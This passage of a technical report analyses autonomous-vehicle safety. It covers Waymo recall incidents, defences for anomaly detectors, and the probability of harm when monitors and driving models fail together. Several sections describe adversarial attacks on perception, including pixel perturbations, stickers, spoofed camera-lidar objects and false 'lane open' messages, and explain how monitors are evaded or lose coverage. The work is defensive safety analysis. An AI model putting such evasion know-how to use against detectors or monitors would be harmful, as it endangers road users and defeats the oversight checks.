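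These calculations only show which explanations remain possible. To choose between them, the regulator needs the date of each incident and the number of buses the cars encountered. It also needs the cause of each incident, because better software cannot prevent a remote agent's mistake.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also misread road works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events from the spring of 2026. In six cases in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to give the cars better information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

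In its filing, Waymo attributes the events in May to software that failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the software failed to recognise the zone, it treated the road as open even though familiar objects such as cones and signs stood in a dangerous arrangement. If it gave too much weight to other hazards, it may have recognised the zone and still ranked it below another danger. Because of the "and/or", nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven cars made each error. Only a failure to recognise the zone would clearly count against a detector.

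The correction, which Waymo began to install on June 16, addresses both. It improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when the software detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone. The company began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents of cars entering closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software on November 6, but within days three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department called the robotaxis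 an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited both the attempt to pass the rolling road block and the construction zones.

Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States and filed another recall on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem and knew of no collisions or injuries from it.

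In June, the safety researcher Phil Koopman had already questioned, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, how Waymo checks its quick corrections before relying on them. He also asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, had made errors harder to repair. The autumn incidents strengthen the first doubt, but the recall filings do not resolve the second, which Koopman raised only as a question. Another explanation is that "entering a closed lane" covers many different scenes, and a correction for some of them does not fix the others. Waymo describes recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety and maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

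### Officers who direct traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it came after a collision in which something briefly blocked a Waymo car's view of the officer whose directions it was following. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on November 6.

An officer's signal overrides the traffic lights, even after a van hides the officer from view. A car that uses only what is currently in view could start following the lights again. The published account does not establish that this happened, but the case illustrates why context has to include memory. Wang and colleagues found that some commercial cars already store traffic signs in memory. However, a sign applies at a fixed place, while an officer may change the instruction at any moment, so the car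 also has to determine how long to rely on the last signal it detected.

Hogan raises further difficulties, such as a person who is not a police officer waving cars through a red light. The gesture and the junction may look the same whether or not the person is an officer, so a human driver infers the person's authority from a uniform, a parked patrol car or the behaviour of other drivers. The language models that gave different answers about the traffic officer had an easier task, because they only had to detect that the scene might be difficult.

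### Why these cases give no miss rate for a detector

All the Waymo and Cruise cases concern whole driving systems. When a car passed a school bus, its anomaly detector may have raised no alarm, the planning software may have overridden an alarm, or the car may have had no such detector. The public filings do not show which of these happened. In the January 12 incident, the car requested help, but the NTSB does not identify which component triggered the request.

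Calculating a miss rate also requires a count of all dangerous scenes, including those the car handled well. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked how the company detects such buses, when remote staff may let a car proceed, and which measures it uses to judge the system's performance. Waymo could request confidential treatment for its answers. Bot Mutiny reports that the regulator's summary of the recall query marks even the total number of incidents as confidential.

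Distance driven is a poor substitute for the missing count of encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles in the roughly seven weeks when it received the 12 citations, which is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles contained no stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't show how often an encounter led to a citation. Twelve citations would be 0.1% of encounters if the cars had met 12,000 stopped buses, but 10% if they had met 120.

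Which cases become known also depends on whether anyone outside the company records them. The bus in Austin carried cameras to record vehicles that pass it illegally, and the school district collected the evidence. A car that misreads a closed lane on an empty road at night may leave no record except the company's own.

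## Which defences reduce these failures, and what do they cost?

Defences against attack either make the anomaly score harder to change or compare it with evidence from another source. Defences against misread context give the detector information that a camera image lacks, such as map data. Most of these defences add computing time or false alarms, and some leave the car less room to stop.

### Training on attacked images

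In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while they train it. At each step, software searches for the change δ to a training image x that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ: average over x of max loss(x + δ; θ), with δ in Δ

Δ is again the set of changes available to the attacker. A detector needs training against both attacks that cause misses and attacks that cause false alarms. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* notes that earlier detectors tended to treat attacked images as abnormal, so an attack on an ordinary scene caused a false alarm.

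The gain can be large, as RODEO's average result under attack showed. But if the search for δ takes ten steps, each training image needs about eleven times as much computation. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) add in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that retraining gives up the main convenience of add-on detectors, which is that engineers can attach them to a finished network. The network can also still fail against a kind of attack it wasn't trained on, according to Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. For example, training against faint pixel changes may not help with a printed sign.

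### Scoring many noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues leave the network as it is. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an image 25 times, scores every copy and takes the median. It also measures how widely the scores spread, because scores of unfamiliar images tend to be less stable. In their convention, a higher score means a more normal image:

S = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

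S_med is the median, σ_med is the spread, S₉₅ is the value that 95% of normal images exceed, and λ sets the size of the stability bonus. Only images above S₉₅ get the bonus, because some very unfamiliar images have stable but low scores.

The table shows the AUROC of fDBD, a detector that measures how close an image lies to the boundary between two categories. The normal images were small colour photographs.

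| Limit on each pixel change | Attacker's aim | fDBD alone | fDBD with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Miss | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 2/255 | False alarm | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 8/255 | Miss | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 8/255 | False alarm | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Against the stronger attack, ROSS improves a detector from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. The attacks in these tests targeted the underlying score, so an attacker who targeted the median might do better, as Carlini and Wagner's informed attacker did against earlier detectors. ROSS also multiplies the computation required, so a camera recording ten frames a second would need 250 scores a second. Stronger noise makes the detector less accurate on unattacked images.

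### What a certificate promises

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's decision. The simplest kind needs a number L such that the score never changes by more than L times the size of the change to the input:

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

No change of size ε or less can therefore push the score below s(x) − Lε. An alarm is certain to survive if s(x) > τ + Lε, a rule that *EcoDefender* (2025) applies to abnormal network traffic. With τ = 7, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, any score above 8 gives a certified alarm. A score of 6 or less gives certified silence, so the attacker cannot force a false alarm. Between 6 and 8, the detector still works but has no guarantee.

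*ARTA* (2026), a detector for sensor readings over time, restrains L by limiting how much each layer of the network can amplify a change. Its analysis does not provide a global guarantee. In a deep network, the layers' limits multiply, so L can become so large that almost every score falls in the uncertified band.

Noise offers another way to get a certificate. Suppose the detector adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and uses the median score. Let p be the share of noisy copies that score above the threshold. The median stays above the threshold for every change of size ε or less if

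p > Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and size means the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For ε = σ, more than 84% of the copies must score above the threshold, and for ε = 2σ, nearly 98%. The detector has to estimate these shares from a sample. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) does so by sorting the sampled scores and computing bounds on the percentiles, and more samples give a better estimate of the certified size.

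More noise would allow a larger ε, but it also hides the anomaly. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) calls this a major limitation. On one group of industrial images, it certified an AUROC of at least 0.982 for any change of size 0.2 or less.

The certified limit of 0.2 is tiny compared with the change a sticker makes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a sticker 40 pixels square covers 4,800 values in three colour channels. A change of total size 0.2, spread evenly over them, alters each by 0.2/√4,800 = 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale. A sticker that altered each value by 0.5 would make a change of size 35, about 170 times the limit. A lamp that brightens the whole image would also exceed it.

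Researchers can certify a detector against a set of changes that fits the threat better. *Fortifying Time Series* measures the size of a change by dynamic time warping, a distance that tolerates shifts and stretches in time. For stickers, the set would have to include every possible colouring of a region of a given size. If that region is large enough to cover the hazard, no certificate is possible for a detector that uses only the image, because the attacked image may contain no trace of the hazard.

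A certificate also holds when the detector is wrong. If the detector wrongly gives a truck carrying traffic lights a low anomaly score without any attack, the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input will not cause an alarm.

### Comparing one sensor with another

An attack on the camera often leaves the radar untouched, so the car can compare their distance estimates. In a hypothetical system, these estimates have a standard error of 2 metres for the camera and 0.5 metres for the radar. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06 metres. Suppose the car raises an alarm when the difference exceeds three times that, or 6.2 metres. An attacker who shifts the camera's estimate by 4 metres would usually escape detection, and ordinary errors would still cause false alarms in 0.27% of comparisons, or about 97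 times an hour at ten comparisons a second.

Cars often merge their sensor data without such a check. Zhou and colleagues used recorded drives to test five networks that combine camera and radar data. They blurred or distorted the camera images in some tests and corrupted the radar data in others. The mildest vertical blur reduced a standard accuracy score for object detection by 14% in one network and 20% in another. It also raised the average error of one of the distance-estimating networks to 3.5 times its normal value. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced the two networks' detection scores by only about 3%.

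The networks resisted the radar attacks largely because they relied on the camera. The object detection networks commonly use the camera image to propose objects and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, so radar cannot reveal an object the camera missed. Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit consistency checks but did not test any.

An attacker can also falsify the camera and lidar data together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated a false object at the same place in both, and found that this agreement could mislead the perception system that combines the two data sources.

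*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) includes a check that needs no extra sensor. It tests whether two programs agree about the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that labels every pixel. Running the second program takes extra computing time, and the check would miss an attack that misleads both programs in the same way.

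### Maps, location and messages

A map can help a car recognise objects that are not serving their usual function. If the camera detects a traffic light where the map shows no junction, the light may be cargo on a truck. But genuine temporary lights at road works may also be missing from the map, so the car should respond to the mismatch with caution rather than ignore the light. An outdated map can also mislead the car by showing a newly closed lane as open, and an error in the car's estimate of its own location can cause false mismatches.

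Radio messages can provide information that is missing from the map. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes beacons that mark work zones, and early deployments in which roadside units warn drivers about stopped school buses. A message that the bus's signals were active could have corrected the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin in January 2026. It might not have helped in the earlier incidents, where Waymo's cars recognised the bus and then moved off to clear its path.

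These messages require equipment on the road or in other vehicles, and a missing message does not prove that a lane is open. Liu and colleagues list trust and conflicting information among the open problems. An attacker could also keep the car moving by sending a false "lane open" message.

### Checking the control decision

*Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) presents CADCA, which decides whether a car should carry out a steering, braking or acceleration command. Chen and Shin built it to cope with false messages and faulty sensors in cars where a human driver and the automation may give conflicting commands.

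CADCA compares data in small, overlapping groups. For example, a nearby car reports a speed of 20 metres a second, but its reported positions a tenth of a second apart differ by only 1 metre, so at least one of these values is wrong. If the radar distance agrees with the positions, the speed is most likely wrong, and CADCA can replace it with 10 metres a second, the speed calculated from the positions.

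Often several explanations fit the data. In that case, CADCA builds several possible versions of the scene and estimates the time to a collision for each command in each version. If only one command risks a collision, the car follows the other. If both do, it follows the one that leaves more time before a collision in the most likely version.

Chen and Shin tested CADCA in more than 15,700 simulated cases. When the attacker falsified one quantity, such as another car's speed, CADCA blocked at least 92.9% of the commands that would have caused a collision and blocked no safe commands. Its headline success rate of 98% applies to rear-end collisions. When the attacker made another car's entire message false but consistent, its success rate stayed above 92% for sudden braking ahead and for side collisions. It fell to 42–64% for unsafe lane changes and at junctions, where the other vehicle's movements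 are harder to predict. When the sensors were also badly degraded, CADCA blocked up to 10.5% of safe commands in one type of scenario.

CADCA's main weakness is that it looks for contradictions, so it can miss an attacker who falsifies all the data consistently. It also reasons only about how vehicles move, so it cannot interpret cones or an officer's gestures. Delay is a smaller drawback, since the check took 33 milliseconds with 50 vehicles on a 2016 laptop.

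### Asking a model whether the anomaly matters

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tested a second stage like that of Sinha and colleagues on robot arms doing jobs such as soldering and pouring coffee, but used a vision-language model. The system, FIDeL, compares each camera image with stored recordings of successful work. When enough regions of the image look abnormal, it sends Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, the image, a normal image from the same stage of the task, a map of the suspicious regions and a description of the job. The model classifies the anomaly as either a failure or something harmless, such as a person walking past in the background.

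Without the second stage, harmless anomalies caused many false alarms. On the soldering task, counting harmless anomalies as acceptable lowered the share of acceptable observations that passed by 23 percentage points. With the second stage, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of the other observations. The model also dismissed a few failures, which added misses.

The resulting false alarm rate of 25% is close to that of Elhafsi and colleagues' detector and would be far too high for a car. The second stage also takes a lot of computation, and frequent first-stage alarms slow the system down. Because FIDeL matches each image to the most similar stored moment, it can miss errors in the order of events, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence. A car's detector could miss a rolling road block for the same reason.

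A language model might also help explain an alarm afterwards. The cause matters because a faulty camera affects one car, while an altered sign can affect every car that passes. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, created AutoSec-X, a set of 40 written road scenarios, to test whether language models can tell sensor errors from manipulation. Half the scenarios follow the US manual on road signs and half break it, for example with a stop sign beside a 65 mph highway. The researchers asked nine models whether each scenario was inconsistent.

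The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right in 37 of 40 scenarios, and the worst was right in 20, the number expected from guessing. The largest Gemini model tested was right in 35, so size alone did not bring higher accuracy. With only 40 scenarios, the best result is compatible with a true accuracy between 80% and 98%.

The test is narrower than its stated aim. The 20 harmless scenarios contain correctly placed signs, not sensor errors, so a high score shows only that a model can recognise broken sign rules. Some labels are also debatable, such as an "adversarial" scenario with a school-zone sign at night with its beacon off, which many drivers would find normal. Fernandez and colleagues intend the method for analysing stored records after a drive, so it would not help a car decide whether to brake.

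### Preparing the fallback in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm. It uses a language model to list ways things could go wrong in the current surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". It also uses a vision-language model to pick out possible safe places, such as empty roofs where a drone could land.

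FORTRESS embeds each danger on the list and the description of each place. The distance between a place and a danger is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. FORTRESS treats the place as unsafe if this distance is below a limit that nearly all known safe descriptions exceed. For example, "person on a ladder" is close to "worker injury", even though a person or a ladder alone may be harmless. After an alarm, a planner looks for a route that avoids the unsafe places and ends at a prepared safe one.

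The table compares FORTRESS with o4-mini, a reasoning model that judged each description directly. The road descriptions were artificial, and the other data came from a four-legged robot in a room under construction.

| Method | Road: dangers flagged | Road: safe cases flagged | Robot: dangers flagged | Robot: safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, OpenAI embeddings | 83% | 2% | 51% | 18% |
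| FORTRESS, Voyage AI embeddings | 81% | 2% | 59% | 13% |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 embeddings | 65% | 10% | 82% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 15% | 100% | 30% |

The OpenAI embeddings gave the best balance on the road descriptions and the worst on the robot, so an engineer cannot rely on results from one setting to choose an embedding model for another. The direct judgements caught more dangers but raised many more false alarms.

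Listing dangers before an alarm saves a lot of time. On the drone, this step took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the planner took 1.28 seconds.

FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, so it does not reduce that monitor's misses. It addresses cases like the Cruise crash, where the car detected a collision and selected a dangerous fallback. Even there, having "near human" on the list would have helped only if the car had detected the woman underneath it. People still write the general fallback strategies, and the system does not yet handle moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic.

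### Trading misses, false alarms and delay

Moving the detection threshold reduces either false alarms or missed dangers but increases the other. Suppose the scores of ordinary and dangerous scenes follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |

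A second stage can improve this trade-off. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real dangers it receives and dismisses 80% of the false alarms, independently of the first stage's score. With the first stage's threshold at 1.00, the whole system has a 3% false alarm rate and misses 24% of the dangers. To reach the same false alarm rate alone, the first stage would need a threshold of about 1.85 and would miss 44% of the dangers.

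The price is time. A car that travels at speed v, brakes at a constant rate a and detects a hazard at distance D can spend at most

t = D/v − v/(2a)

on its decision if it is to stop in time. For a hazard 60 metres away and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, that leaves 3.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 80 km/h. At 100 km/h, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once. The 1.3 seconds that FORTRESS needed after an alarm would fit at 50 km/h but not at 80.

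The car can gain time by slowing down while the second stage decides, but it then slows for every first-stage alarm, including those the second stage later dismisses.

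## How does a detector failure become a probability of harm?

A miss by the anomaly detector hurts nobody by itself. For harm to follow, the car must meet a hazardous situation, the driving model must handle it wrongly, the detector must stay silent, and nothing else may prevent the crash. Engineers draw such a sequence as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step and puts a probability on each branch. Multiplying along the path that ends in harm gives

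rate of harm = rate of hazardous situations × P(driving model fails) × P(detector misses, given that failure) × P(harm, given both)

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes a similar chain from ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any broken part. In the paper's example, bad weather or an obstacle's odd appearance makes the perception software overlook a stopped vehicle. The car doesn't brake, and it hits the stopped vehicle unless that vehicle's driver moves out of the way. Overlooking an obstacle for a moment may do no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards. A driving-model failure in the tree therefore means an error that lasts long enough to be dangerous, and an alarm that comes too late to help counts as a miss.

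All the figures in this example are illustrative, including those added to it later.

| Step | Illustrative figure | Events in a million hours, with detector | Events in a million hours, no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Driving model fails | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| Detector misses | 10% | 5 | – |
| Harm follows | 20% | 1 | 10 |

The detector reduces the rate of harm from 10 to 1 harmful events per million hours, assuming that the fallback always works after a correct alarm. If the fallback failed after 10% of the 45 correct alarms, with the same 20% chance of harm, it would add 0.9 harmful events and nearly double the total. The rest of the example leaves out fallback failures.

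### Why a benchmark miss rate does not fit the formula

The formula requires the share of the driving model's failures in which the detector raises no alarm, but benchmarks usually measure the share of unusual images that the detector misses. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should test detectors on the model's errors instead.

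One of their examples shows how far the two rates can differ. A network labelled 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph and no original would have no misses and no false alarms on a benchmark of unusual images. But in a test with 1,000 photographs of each kind, the network would make 63 errors on the originals, and the detector would miss them all. It would catch the network's 196 errors on the brightened photographs, so it would miss 24% of the 259 errors overall. It would also flag 804 photographs that the network labelled correctly.

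The result also depends on the mix of images. If only 1% of the photographs were brightened, the same detector would miss 97% of the errors, because nearly all the errors would occur on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 sets of unusual images with two networks. They found that very good benchmark results can give a false impression of safety, and that the benchmark did not identify the best monitor for catching errors. Poor results can also mislead, because a detector that does badly on subtle anomalies may still suit a driving model that fails only in very strange scenes.

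### When the driving model and the detector fail together

Suppose the 10% miss rate in the example comes from a test on all hazardous situations, including those the driving model handles well. Using it in the formula assumes the detector does equally well on the situations the driving model handles badly. But darkness or heavy rain can make a scene difficult for both the detector and the driving model. In the next table, a fifth of the hazardous situations are difficult.

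| Situations in a million hours | Number | Driving model fails | Detector misses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 200 | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) | 20 |
| Easy | 800 | 0 | 20 (2.5%) | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 20 |

The overall rates are still 5% and 10%, but the detector misses 20 of the driving model's 50 failures, or 40%. If each missed failure has a 20% chance of causing harm, the rate of harm rises from 1 to 4 per million hours.

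Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that systems A and B fail in a particular situation, and p_A and p_B their averages over all situations. Then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when situations that are difficult for one system tend to be difficult for the other. In the table, the product is 0.005 and the covariance is 0.015, which add up to 0.02, or 20 situations in 1,000. The two average failure rates alone do not determine the covariance.

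Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which programs written to do the same job did not fail independently. A second system can still help. Airbus aircraft have long flown with diverse flight-control software, apparently without a critical failure where the designers used diversity. In the example, 4 in a million is also much better than 10 in a million. But it is hard to prove how much a particular second system helps.

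A common shortcut is to overestimate each failure rate before multiplying, in the hope that this makes up for the dependence between failures. In the example, doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% would still give only 2 in a million, half the correct figure. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo replace this informal practice with a calculation based on an assessor's probability that the dependence is "not worse than independence".

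### Common causes

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes the driving model and the detector fail together. If such a cause disables the detector in a third of the driving model's failures, and the detector misses 10% of the rest, the combined miss rate is again 40%. Improving the detector so that it misses only 1% of the rest would reduce the rate of harm only from 4 to 3.4 in a million, while removing the common cause would reduce it to 1 in a million.

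Shared training data is one such cause. If the recordings contain a mistake, both systems may learn to treat it as normal. Guérin and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit a monitor to all the network's training images, including those the network still labels wrongly, which teaches the monitor to accept some of the network's errors. The monitors improved when Guérin and colleagues removed these images before fitting.

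A monitor and the component it checks can also fail together because they share sensors. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the component, so glare may hide a pedestrian from both. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases, give the example of two cameras whose software each detects 85% of vehicles. Both cameras miss a vehicle about 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but 15% of the time if they always miss the same vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for extra care in showing independence when different algorithms use the same images.

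If the driving model gives two scenes the same features, a detector that scores those features cannot tell the scenes apart. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds information from a separate, general-purpose model to address failures in which the driving model's features look normal.

A single attack aimed at both systems is a deliberate common cause of failure. It may take less effort if both systems rely on the same sensor, because heat that hides a pedestrian from a thermal camera also hides the pedestrian from every program that uses the camera's images.

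Separate sensors do not help if a shared rule discards the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but it could not send its commands. An independent device measured the low fuel level and produced a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that device's warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. A car's second stage, which dismisses harmless alarms, could fail in the same way if it relied on the driving model's own report that all was well.

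### How a better driving model can make the car less safe

Even without a common cause, a detector's miss rate depends on which driving model it monitors. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses a main program paired with a checker. The checker's coverage is the share of the main program's errors that it detects, or 1 minus the miss rate.

One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of a number, with a checker that raises an alarm when the result exceeds 1. The checker catches a result of 1.3 but accepts 0.5 when the correct answer is 0.9. If an update to the program removes all the errors above 1 and leaves the others, the checker's coverage falls to zero, although the checker hasn't changed.

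Popov and Strigini conclude that a detector's coverage depends on both the detector and the program it monitors. A change in the program's faults, or in how people use the program, could in principle move the coverage anywhere between 0 and 100%, though they consider the extremes unlikely. An update to the program is certain to make the pair safer only if it corrects some failures and introduces none. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it can change the network's response to any input.

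Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. They saved five versions of a learned driving model at successive stages of training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with a lidar, which the driving model did not use, and braked when a collision was near. The researchers recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it to see whether the monitor would have prevented any crash.

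The table compares the second version of the driving model with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, second version alone | Crashes per km, fifth version alone | Crashes per km, second version with monitor | Crashes per km, fifth version with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
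| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

In all four traffic conditions, the fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor but more often with it. With twice the vehicles, the fifth version alone had 26% fewer crashes, but the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%. The crash rate of the whole car therefore rose by 18% (0.74 × 1.6 = 1.18). The additional training had removed many of the errors that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining errors were ones it could not.

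An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version of the driving model and assumed it still applied to the fifth would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the driving model and the monitor together whenever the driving model changes.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres at best. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen, and do not claim that it is common in real cars. Training did not always make the car worse. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first in every traffic condition, and the monitor reduced the crash rate of every version.

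### Adding the harm from false alarms

The monitor in that simulation could not cause a crash, because the researchers let it brake only in the last two seconds before a collision. On a road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues say happens often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Rueß and Burton (2022) also warn in *Safe AI* that wrongly triggered emergency braking might cause severe harm.

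The rate of harm from false alarms is the number of false alarms per hour times the probability that one leads to a harmful crash. Suppose the detector raises one false alarm per 100 hours, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a harmful crash. False alarms then add an average of one harmful crash per million hours.

| Harmful events in a million hours | After driving-model failures | After false alarms | Total |
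|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Detector misses 10% of the failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Detector misses 40% of the failures | 4 | 1 | 5 |

With dependence and false alarms included, the detector halves the harm instead of reducing it by 90%. If it raised six false alarms per 100 hours, it would cause as much harm as it prevented. One false alarm an hour would cause 100 harmful events in a million hours, ten times the harm with no detector.

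These totals count every harmful crash equally. A low-speed rear-end collision usually causes less harm than hitting a pedestrian, so a fuller calculation would weight each crash by its severity.

The chance of harm also varies from one false alarm to the next. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. An onboard monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible and therefore a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. An anomaly detector may have the same weakness, because it is most likely to raise a false alarm in an unusual situation, where a sudden stop may be unusually dangerous. If so, the average chance of harm per false alarm on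 quiet roads would understate the danger.

### Is a simple monitor easier to assure?

A monitor only has to recognise danger, so it can be much simpler than the driving system. Engineers can test a simple program more thoroughly and may even be able to prove that it meets its specification. Some also expect a simple monitor to make different errors from the driving system because it does a different job, but Popov and Strigini caution that similar intuitions about separately written programs turned out to be wrong.

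Littlewood and Rushby found a version of the argument that does not depend on this intuition. Their version came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is much simpler and hard-wired. Nobody could plausibly claim that the software was free of faults, but such a claim was conceivable for the simpler system.

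Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails when needed, and q_B the probability that the simple system contains any fault that could ever make it fail. If the simple system has no such fault, the pair cannot fail, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = p_A × q_B

Multiplying p_A by q_B is valid because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't, and a difficult situation doesn't change that. The bound covers the worst case, in which a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. Littlewood and Rushby then add a probability C for common causes, such as a mistake in the requirements for both systems. With their suggested values of p_A = 1 in 1,000, q_B = 1 in 100 and C = 1 in 100,000, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either system could at most halve the total.

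For a monitor that watches another system continuously, they derive a similar bound that includes false alarms:

risk per hour ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A × q₁) + c₂(M₂ + F₂ × q₂)

Here c₁ is the loss from an undetected failure and c₂ the loss from a false alarm. M₁ and M₂ are the hourly rates of undetected failures and false alarms that come from shared parts, such as sensors. F_A is the main system's failure rate. q₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure, and q₂ is the probability that it has a fault that could cause a false alarm. F₂ is the rate of false alarms if it has the second kind of fault. A q₁ of 1 in 1,000 would greatly reduce the risk from undetected failures, but q₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million unless false alarms cause little loss or tests show that F₂ is small.

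This argument does not work for a learned anomaly detector. Engineers already know that the detector misses some dangers, so q₁ is 1 and the first part of the bound becomes c₁(M₁ + F_A), which gives the detector no credit. In the running example, the bound on harm from driving-model failures would stay at 10 in a million. The detector may still prevent most of that harm, but showing this requires measuring how often it misses the driving model's failures. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, similarly limits the simple product to special cases in which one system is simple enough that it might be perfect.

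A monitor that doesn't use machine learning can still miss danger. The one that Terrosi and colleagues tested had no learned parts and used its own sensor, yet it failed to prevent 24 to 46% of the crashes, depending on the driving model and the traffic. A proof can show that a program brakes whenever the lidar detects an obstacle within a set distance, but not that the lidar detects every obstacle or that every danger is an obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about Flight 903, where the monitor did what its specification required. How well a measurement indicates danger varies by situation, so engineers have to express it as a failure rate.

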